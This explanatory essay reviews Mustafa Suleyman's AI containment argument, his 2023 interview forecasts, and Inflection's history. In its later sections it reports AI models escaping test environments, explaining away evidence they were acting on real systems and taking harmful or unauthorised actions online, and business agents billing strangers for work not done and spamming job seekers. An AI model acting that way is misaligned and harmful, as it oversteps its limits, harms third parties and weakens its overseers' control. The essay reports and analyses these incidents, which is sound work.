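# Mustafa Suleyman's case for containing AI, and what happened to Inflection

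## What is Suleyman's containment argument, and what experience lay behind it?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology executive who now runs Microsoft's AI division. He left Oxford University without a degree to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later advised the Mayor of London on human rights. In 2010 he founded DeepMind, a London AI research laboratory, with his childhood friend Demis Hassabis and the researcher Shane Legg. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Suleyman led the laboratory's applied division, which looked for practical uses of its research, and moved to a policy job at Google at the end of 2019. In 2022 he left to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

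In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, argue that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, will soon put great power into very many hands, and that societies must find ways to keep control of both. Suleyman calls this control containment. He drew on the book in an hour-long interview with Rob Wiblin on 1 September 2023, the week it came out. The interview was for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. Wiblin asked when AI systems would become dangerous, which rules governments should impose on the companies that build them, and whether Inflection was speeding up a dangerous race.

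### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) defines containment as the "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. This includes the ability to keep a technology from spreading at all. The means can be technical, cultural, legal or political, such as an off switch, a laboratory's habit of reporting its accidents, a licence or a treaty. Containment is therefore wider than alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. A system that followed its user's wishes perfectly could still help that user make a weapon, which would be a failure of containment.

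Suleyman starts his argument by observing that inventors seldom control how their inventions are used. Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. Some technologies even defeat their own purpose, as antibiotics do when overuse makes them less effective. Suleyman calls these "revenge effects", and they are harder to foresee the more people can use and adapt a technology.

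Suleyman also argues from history. He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet, that spread across the world, according to US Air Force captain Brad Worley's Air University review of *The Coming Wave*. AI and synthetic biology together make up the 25th. Rulers tried to hold back some of the earlier ones. The Ottoman Empire restricted printing in Arabic script, and Tokugawa Japan and the China of the Qianlong emperor resisted foreign technology more broadly. None of these efforts worked in the long run, according to the paraphrase of the book in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, who reviewed the book in *AI’s Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), think professional historians would find the image of waves simplistic. But Suleyman's argument needs only the narrower claim that useful general-purpose technologies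 have tended to spread whatever rulers did.

He then names four features that make the new technologies harder to contain than the old.

- They are general in use. The same model can serve a hospital, a bank and a weapons designer, so a restriction aimed at the harm also cuts into the benefits. A single-task technology in a small niche would be much easier to confine.
- They evolve fast. Each round of development feeds the next and costs keep falling, so a rule can be out of date soon after a legislature passes it.
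- Their impact is asymmetric. A few people with a laptop or a small laboratory could do damage that once required an army or a large industrial base.
- They are increasingly autonomous. Systems act with less and less human direction, and some already carry out parts of their own research and development, which makes their behaviour harder to predict.

Strong incentives also drive AI development. Suleyman mentioned two to Wiblin, rivalry between states and researchers' wish to work in the open. Wiblin added profit, and Suleyman agreed. Because so many parties have a reason to build AI, one company's decision to stop would do little to change the outcome.

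These premises lead to a dilemma. If the technologies spread unchecked, somebody may use them to cause a catastrophe, for instance with an engineered pathogen. But a state that tried to prevent every such act would have to watch its citizens so closely that it became a dystopia. Suleyman describes a narrow path between these outcomes, which societies must walk indefinitely. He accepts that this path will offend liberal instincts. In a passage that P2P Foundation reproduces, he writes that limiting the spread of dangerous technology means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and adds that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

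The titles of the first chapter and the last two outline the argument: "Containment Is Not Possible", "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book supports the first of these. The step from "is not" to "must be" is a resolution, since the horror of the alternatives is no evidence that containment can work. The position is coherent because Suleyman defines containment broadly. In the strong sense, it means stopping a general-purpose technology for good, and the whole historical record is evidence against that. In the weaker sense, it means slowing a technology, limiting it and steering its use, and Suleyman claims only that the wave can be slowed for some time and in some areas. Most of his ten steps aim at the weaker kind.

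### The ten steps

Suleyman arranges the steps in widening circles, from the few people who build the technology to the whole of society. The table groups the steps by who must act and keeps the book's numbering.

| Who must act | Steps | What Suleyman asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | 1 technical safety, 4 makers, 8 culture | An "Apollo program" of safety research and a reliable off switch; critics who help to build the technology; open sharing of failures |
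| Companies | 2 audits, 5 businesses | Access for outsiders who inspect and attack the systems; corporate forms that tie profit to a social purpose |
| Governments | 3 choke points, 6 government, 7 alliances | Controls on scarce supplies; licences, in-house expertise and a tax on automation; a counterpart to the nuclear treaties |
| The public | 9 movements | Pressure on all the other groups |
| Everyone | 10 coherence | Nine steps that reinforce one another |

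The step on choke points shows the reasoning in most detail. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies operate at each stage of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits. Six companies dominate cloud computing. A government that restricts sales at one of these points can slow every laboratory downstream without inspecting any of them. The delay is useful only if regulators use it to write rules and engineers use it to build defences, so this step depends on other steps in the plan.

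A trial of the idea was already under way in 2023. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the year before, and Nvidia responded with a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H800. Suleyman told Wiblin that this probably slowed Chinese developers by 30 to 50 per cent, and that they could make up the shortfall by linking together 50 per cent more chips. On that estimate, the controls made progress more expensive but did not stop it. Suleyman also called them "a declaration of economic war" and noted that China had already retaliated. Any treaty under the seventh step would have to include China, so choke points and alliances can conflict, a difficulty that the tenth step acknowledges without resolving.

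### Attempts at oversight inside DeepMind and Google

The fifth step, on companies that unite profit and purpose, grew out of Suleyman's career. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make external oversight part of how the company was run, which he called "a pretty painful exercise".

The effort started when DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes Suleyman as the most eager of the laboratory's leaders to press Google for such a board. Five years after the sale, Google was still keeping the board's workings secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it did anything.

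Suleyman and Wiblin did not discuss DeepMind Health, the unit in which Suleyman's conduct came under scrutiny. From 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns clinicians of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, had failed to comply with data protection law, partly because it had not adequately told patients how it would use their records. The regulator made no finding against DeepMind. Fortune (2019) reported that Suleyman apologised at the time.

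DeepMind Health also had a voluntary panel of independent reviewers, who published reports on its work. In late 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. Google also shelved the DeepMind Health brand and removed Suleyman from the unit's daily management. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, walked out, and the panel ended with the reorganisation. Only the state regulator could issue a binding finding in this episode.

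The best-known attempt was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. According to Suleyman, it had nine independent members and took two years to set up. He said activists on Twitter and university campuses attacked it for including Kay Coles James, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation. By his account, three members resigned, followed by James, and losing half its members within a week made the council untenable.

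The record from 2019 differs on several points. Google's announcement of 26 March, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), listed eight members. According to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), one of them, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, declined the invitation four days later. The philosopher Luciano Floridi criticised the choice of James but stayed, and so did the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The day after Acquisti declined, Google employees started a petition against James that drew almost 2,500 signatures, and on 4 April Google ended the council. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James blamed Google for giving in to a "rage mob" and did not mention resigning.

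Some evidence supports Suleyman's version. The Daily Signal reported that Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, later testified in the Senate that James had decided to withdraw and that the council was no longer viable because of what was happening with other members. Others may have been privately preparing to leave, but only one of the eight members left publicly, and the pressure came largely from inside the company.

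Suleyman blames the collapse of Google's council on a culture in which people will not sit down with those they disagree with, and he told Wiblin that wider public input into AI is hopeless unless that changes. Critics at the time blamed the council's design. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, told the Associated Press that an ethics board needs an institutional framework that provides accountability, and he called the wider trend "ethics-washing". Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its military work, distrusted any board with no authority to restrain the company it advised. Both comments appear in O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Suleyman partly agrees. He told Wiblin that the members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. Nothing obliged Google to keep the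 council, which is why a row over one appointment could destroy it so quickly.

Suleyman's most ambitious scheme was meant to create a legal obligation of that kind. DeepMind's leaders wanted to spin the laboratory out of Google as a "global interest company", which would have had to consider all its stakeholders in its decisions. It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Its charter would have contained an ethics and safety mission for developing artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and it could have spent much of its income on scientific and social aims. Suleyman says the plan failed because Google's parent company, Alphabet, saw what happened to the council and "just got cold feet".

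The dates fit that explanation only loosely. Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fudzilla summarised, but the council had ended two years earlier. DeepMind also had little to bargain with, since it lost £282 million in 2017 and relied on its owner's money. Hassabis said on the same call that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman sat on that board. He had moved to Google in December 2019, after DeepMind staff complained about his management style. The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style* quotes a statement in which the two companies confirmed that an external lawyer had helped them look into the complaints.

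DeepMind has since become even less independent. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up running the laboratory day to day in August 2026. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle drew DeepMind closer to the rest of Google.

When Wiblin asked what might realistically work in place of such boards, Suleyman answered, "I'm really stuck." Academics could test the models, but a young researcher who has seen a lab's secrets may soon take a job with a competitor. He preferred commercial security testers, who already hold clearances, lose business if they leak, and can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. He had discussed the idea with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. But he told Wiblin that the nation-state would have to act on most of the threats in the book.

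### What reviewers objected to

Worley finds most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the cost and bureaucracy they would involve, and thinks the tone is too alarmist to persuade. He also complains that Suleyman focuses on the worst cases and neglects the chance that societies will adapt gradually. Suleyman concedes the difficulty in the book and offers the steps as a start. He could also reply that some steps can work without the others. Export controls on chips existed before the book, and audits don't require a world government. Worley's criticism is strongest against the treaty and the popular movement, which need many parties to act at once.

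Mitcham and Fuchs criticise the idea of an Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon, a hard engineering task with a clear end, and lifting people out of poverty, which has no agreed solution or end point. They think AI safety belongs with poverty. But what Suleyman asks for under technical safety does look like an engineering task. He wants more funding, a legal minimum share of corporate research budgets, rigorous tests before release and an off switch, and he leaves the social problem to his other nine steps.

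That only shifts their objection to the remaining steps, where they ask who is supposed to carry them out. Suleyman writes constantly of what "we" must do, and the word refers at different times to the authors, to engineers, to the West and to all humanity. He acknowledges the problem, calling the grand "we" meaningless at present and proposing to build one. This reply is weak, because a movement that does not yet exist cannot put pressure on anybody. Mitcham and Fuchs acknowledge that legislative efforts in Europe and the United States put something like his sixth and seventh steps into practice. But they doubt that rules from either could bind the rest of the world, and they wonder whether Suleyman has fallen into "pessimism aversion", his own term for the habit of avoiding bad news.

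Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), two reviewers with ties to the US Army, object to the central role of the state in Suleyman's argument. In *The Coming Wave*, a review for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, they accept the containment problem as he describes it. But they argue that no single state can contain technologies that almost anyone will be able to use, and that competition between states helps drive their spread. Containment would then require governments to give up some sovereignty, and they think Suleyman stops short of saying so. His best answer is that his ten steps include treaties, which only states can sign and enforce. He told Wiblin that a "shackled Leviathan", a strong state under legal restraint, keeps dangerous private power in check, and his years at DeepMind gave him reason to doubt that companies would restrain themselves. Khooshabeh and Underwood list options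 from world government to more modest forms of cooperation, but they do not explain what would persuade a government in a technological race to accept any of them.

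## How have the interview's forecasts and proposed rules fared?

Suleyman told Wiblin that he expected misuse risk, harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, to come first. He thought autonomy risk, harm done by a system that acts outside human control, was about ten years away. His forecasts and the rules he wanted governments to pass largely follow from this order.

### Misuse first, autonomy in a decade

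It seemed contradictory to Wiblin that Suleyman thought an AI system might run a lucrative online business within two years, yet saw no need to slow development for perhaps ten. Suleyman replied that a model can help criminals without being dangerous in itself. He saw no sign of runaway recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or its successors and each gain speeds the next. "I stand by a decade timeframe," he told 80,000 Hours. He meant the medium term rather than a particular year, and he put a "nontrivial percentage" on some kind of existential threat arising in that period.

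He thought the date could come sooner if engineers built systems that set their own goals and acted without human oversight, or systems that rewrote their own code or retrained themselves.

He also recommended talking to national security staff about misuse, because they think about hostile actors and threats to the state. He called the obsession with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly everything, a "seismic distraction". Many officials knew only the paperclip story, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, and decided the subject was not for them. Wiblin thought the past year's progress had made such ideas easier to take seriously, and Suleyman agreed.

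Wiblin's last question exposed a drawback of this advice. He asked whether misalignment was already urgent if it could become dangerous in ten years and was hard to solve. Suleyman said he had only been discussing tactics, and added, "We need 10x more people focused on misalignment." The two positions are compatible, but an official who has heard only about misuse has little reason to fund those extra researchers.

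Suleyman was right that misuse would come first. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over the following months in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. But the 2025 attack doesn't fit neatly into Suleyman's distinction between misuse and autonomy. People directed it and an AI system carried out most of it, so autonomy made the misuse worse.

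The clearest evidence on autonomy risk comes from safety tests that went wrong. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the released versions' safeguards.

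Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it called the behaviour misaligned. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. The company worried most about Claude Mythos 5. When researchers re-ran it from points in its incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

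So AI systems have already done harm outside human control, three years into Suleyman's ten-year forecast, but this is far from an existential threat. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. The models also did not improve themselves, so the incidents are not evidence about recursive self-improvement. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and the evaluator METR has agreed to investigate independently.

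The company also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation is not an option for the many useful agents that need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

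Suleyman's forecast covers the decade to 2033, so nobody can yet call it wrong. But he said autonomous capability would be a reason to expect the danger sooner. Models that can attack real companies for a day without human help have that capability.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Suleyman called such models open source and was "pretty confident" that they would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. A gap that long would give governments and defenders time to prepare for each new capability.

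In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements differ mainly in what they test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general ability and hacking skill, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

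| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best US model) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

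Suleyman's forecast was wrong. Even the longest lag in the table is less than half his lower figure, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. The true gap may be somewhat wider than the gap in public scores, since laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. But Suleyman had himself described a trend that helps followers catch up. He said developers were already getting the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from models about a hundredth of its size, and he expected this to continue for three to five years. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

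Suleyman and Wiblin also disagreed about safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Wiblin said it was trivial to remove from a downloaded model, but backed down after Suleyman said it was "pretty hard". AISI has since reported that people with the weights can often reverse it easily, so Wiblin's first answer was closer to the truth.

Both errors strengthen Suleyman's case for limiting future releases. He did not object to Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, which he thought added no material risk because the dangerous information was already on the web. He worried that releasing every new generation would eventually give small groups "state-like powers". He was vague about when this would happen. He had earlier spoken of 20 years, but he told Wiblin that models of the worrying size were "not far away". A company with a closed model can monitor its use, ban a customer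 or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

Suleyman granted that enforcing a limit would be like trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. He also admitted that the argument suited him, since he had raised a lot of money to build a closed model, and called this "a bit of a total conflict of interest". This conflict is a good reason to check his argument, but not to reject it. Wiblin, who did not run an AI company, agreed with him.

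The best counterargument comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models. When Anthropic announced a version of Claude Mythos in April 2026, its hacking ability alarmed many people, and Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since reached that level of hacking ability. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concludes that a leak of Mythos would have sped up an existing problem rather than created a new kind of disaster.

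Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Lambert published his essay after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, and he admits he is nervous about his conclusion. Epoch AI reported the same month that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Lambert replies that a working exploit is only one step in a real attack. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as criminals, who can change tactics in a week.

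Lambert's argument is fairly strong for software, because developers can repair a flaw once somebody finds it. It is much weaker for engineered pathogens, which Suleyman and Wiblin also discussed. A vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update, and a month without a disaster offers little reassurance because a release cannot be undone.

Open models also have benefits unrelated to security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a crop-disease tool that works offline on East African farmers' phones. The kind of limit Suleyman wanted would not affect these projects, since he objected only to future frontier models.

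No such limit exists in the United States. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. A ban in the United States alone wouldn't cover Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese companies behind Kimi and GLM. Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

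### The Modern Turing Test

Suleyman proposed a "Modern Turing Test" that would judge AI by what it can do, rather than by whether it can pass for a human in conversation, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950. To pass, a system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by running an online business. He thought this plausible within two years "with minor human oversight". A person might register the company and manage the bank account, while the system would invent a product, negotiate with manufacturers and arrange delivery.

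The forecast's two years ended in 2025, and in published trials from 2026, agents still fell far short of it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, ran the most direct trial. In its benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents must come up with business ideas and make as much profit as they can. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

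The test was harsher than Suleyman's, which allowed some human help and several months. An earlier experiment came closer to his conditions. *World's first AI store manager* describes an agent called Luna that received $100,000, signed a lease in San Francisco, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a September news report that found the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. An AI-run café in Stockholm did better, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a glowing account of its first two weeks, but strong sales over that period don't amount to the tenfold return in Suleyman's test.

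Agents do much better in simulation than with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average, roughly 31 times its starting balance.

Suleyman was therefore right about many of the component tasks and wrong about the profit. One trial also bears on his distinction between misuse and autonomy. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Nobody had asked the agents to commit fraud, and the researchers voided the invoices.

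### Three rules for legislators

Wiblin asked which of the voluntary commitments AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023 should become law in the United States and Britain. Suleyman proposed three rules, not all of them from that list.

**Audits of scale.** Suleyman wanted companies to be required to answer the question "What size is your latest model?" The United States adopted a version of this within two months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department drafted a rule for regular reports but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

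States have filled part of the gap. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but don't have to reveal how much computing power they used. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in 2027. Britain has passed no comparable law.

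The European Union has come closest to what Suleyman asked for. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and must document the number of operations for regulators. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

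However, the amount of computation used to train a model has become a poorer guide to its danger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took only 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, but it scores far higher on Epoch's index of capability. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list on other grounds, but this requires someone to test what the model can do.

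Suleyman's second rule was that it "just should not be possible" for a model to make it easier for non-specialists to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. No law in the United States or the EU sets that standard for AI models. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their largest models. A code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those risks, but signing it is voluntary. A California law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with such weapons. Both laws regulate how a company handles the danger but leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the company. US federal law still largely leaves companies to set their own limits on what a model may teach.

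**Keeping models out of elections.** This was Suleyman's most far-reaching proposal. He said people should not be able to ask a chatbot whom it would vote for, or even how two candidates differ. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information and that open-weight models would escape the rule, but he thought large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google could at least forbid electioneering in their terms of service.

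Neither the United States nor the EU has made this law. The EU's AI Act classes systems designed to sway voters as high-risk, which brings extra duties but no ban. Ordinary chatbots still discuss candidates, and some even recommended them before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reports in an NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The story also covers a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The error rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in three for Claude and one in four for Copilot, which is made by Microsoft, Suleyman's present employer. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards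 may have been inactive, but the non-profit got comparable results on the website.

Other evidence is more favorable to the chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to a search engine instead, but AI tools were becoming more accurate. He also asked what the alternative was, since few voters will spend hours researching candidates at a county office.

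These results support a narrower rule than Suleyman's. A chatbot could send people to the election authority for dates and polling places and decline to recommend a candidate, but explain what the candidates propose. Velez's warning that the tools probably favour the more vocal candidates would still apply.

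## Why did Suleyman build a large AI company, and what happened to it?

In *The Coming Wave* Suleyman argues for "buying time, slowing down", so that people can work on answers before the technology overtakes them. While he was promoting the book, Inflection was building one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Wiblin told him that listeners kept asking whether he was helping to speed up the race he wanted to slow. Suleyman said he was not. He argued that the danger lay in the spread of power, not in training a model, and that others would build the models whatever he did. He also said that taking part gave him influence and that Inflection was staying away from the riskiest capabilities.

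### The defence

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that a training run of the size he was planning was not dangerous in itself. He rejected the idea that a model might become large enough to deceive its makers and get "out of the box". He said that even a model trained with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would still be a chatbot until somebody gave it wider goals and the means to act.

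But training frontier models also helps spread power, because open-weight models follow within months. When a company reaches a new capability early, everybody else probably gets it sooner too.

Some laboratory leaders now want to limit training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his proposal, a laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. That gives Suleyman some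 support, since much of a model's ability to act comes from that stage. But the leading laboratories now add it routinely, so a frontier model seldom remains only a chatbot.

Every laboratory can argue, as Suleyman did, that others would build the models anyway, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The argument can still be true of one small company, depending on how closely its rivals were watching. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published some evidence on this in its review of the Microsoft deal, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft's staff seldom mentioned Inflection in their internal documents, and most competitors knew little about its products. Another company, whose name the regulator withheld, had listed Inflection as a potential rival in artificial general intelligence between late 2022 and mid-2023, but did not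 monitor it regularly. This evidence hardly covers competition for chips and researchers, but on the whole it favours Suleyman, because it indicates that Inflection was not making its rivals move faster.

He was just as sceptical of other companies' restraint. When Wiblin said he understood that Anthropic was reluctant to be the first to train or release a more powerful model, Suleyman said it wasn't true that Anthropic was holding back from training at scale. He also scoffed at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company was not training GPT-5. He proposed that companies disclose their computing power, and gave Inflection's figures on the spot. Disclosure is useful because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

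Suleyman cited the voluntary commitments that Inflection signed at the White House in July 2023 as proof of influence. Six larger or better-known companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the same eight commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models' security internally and externally, guard against insider threats and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. Suleyman said that taking part let Inflection make ethics and safety a priority in such discussions. He did not name any commitment that Inflection had proposed or strengthened, so the episode is better evidence of access than of influence. The commitments depended on the companies' goodwill, as did the oversight boards at DeepMind and Google.

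Suleyman gave a related reason for building models, which was that researchers who don't work with the latest systems will always be a couple of years behind in making them safe. He said many safety-minded people at OpenAI and DeepMind shared this view. It is plausible, but the work helps the rest of the world only if the company shares what it learns. Suleyman said Inflection had advanced the state of the art in controlling its models, but in the same answer he said it had published nothing on alignment. OpenAI had just released moderation tools, and Inflection wasn't releasing any. He said it would do more of this work once it was bigger.

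### Pi and its limits

Suleyman's last argument was that Inflection was making a "personal AI" and had chosen not to pursue autonomy, recursive self-improvement or superintelligence.

Suleyman, Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan had founded Inflection in March 2022. Its free chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023. Inflection trained Pi to be a companion and sounding board, with short, friendly replies and what the company called emotional intelligence. At the time of the interview Inflection had only about 40 staff, but it had raised $1.3 billion that year from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. It was a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that requires directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Suleyman recommends this sort of company in the fifth of his ten steps.

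Pi did not write code, and Inflection did not let other developers build products on its model. Suleyman thought these limits made Pi safer. He also said that Pi "isn't susceptible to any of the jailbreaks", meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and invited anyone who found one to send it to him on Twitter. He cited no test results, and an open invitation is a weak test because people who find a jailbreak may have no reason to report it. Pi's narrow abilities were probably the better protection, since attackers had less to gain from jailbreaking a chatbot that could not program or use tools.

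Within about six months, Inflection began to reverse two of the restrictions Suleyman had presented as safety measures. When it released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024, it made claims about the model's abilities in coding and mathematics. By then its website also had a waiting list for businesses that wanted to build on its models, and the CMA describes an "AI studio" for such customers in its early stages. None of this amounts to autonomy or self-improvement, so Suleyman kept to the letter of what he had told Wiblin. But the two restrictions were also product decisions, and Inflection began to reverse them when it needed a broader business.

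Inflection said in March 2024 that Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users, which was respectable for a new product but small for a company with such large computing costs. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits from the UK, well behind the ninth, and its share was flat over the next two months while many rivals grew. The visit data excluded mobile apps. Competitors told the regulator that other chatbots had emotional intelligence too, and some thought price and speed mattered as much or more.

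### How much computing power did Inflection have?

Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection had 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips running and would have 22,000 by December 2023. He said that within 18 months, Inflection would use its computing power to train models 100 times larger than the then-current frontier models.

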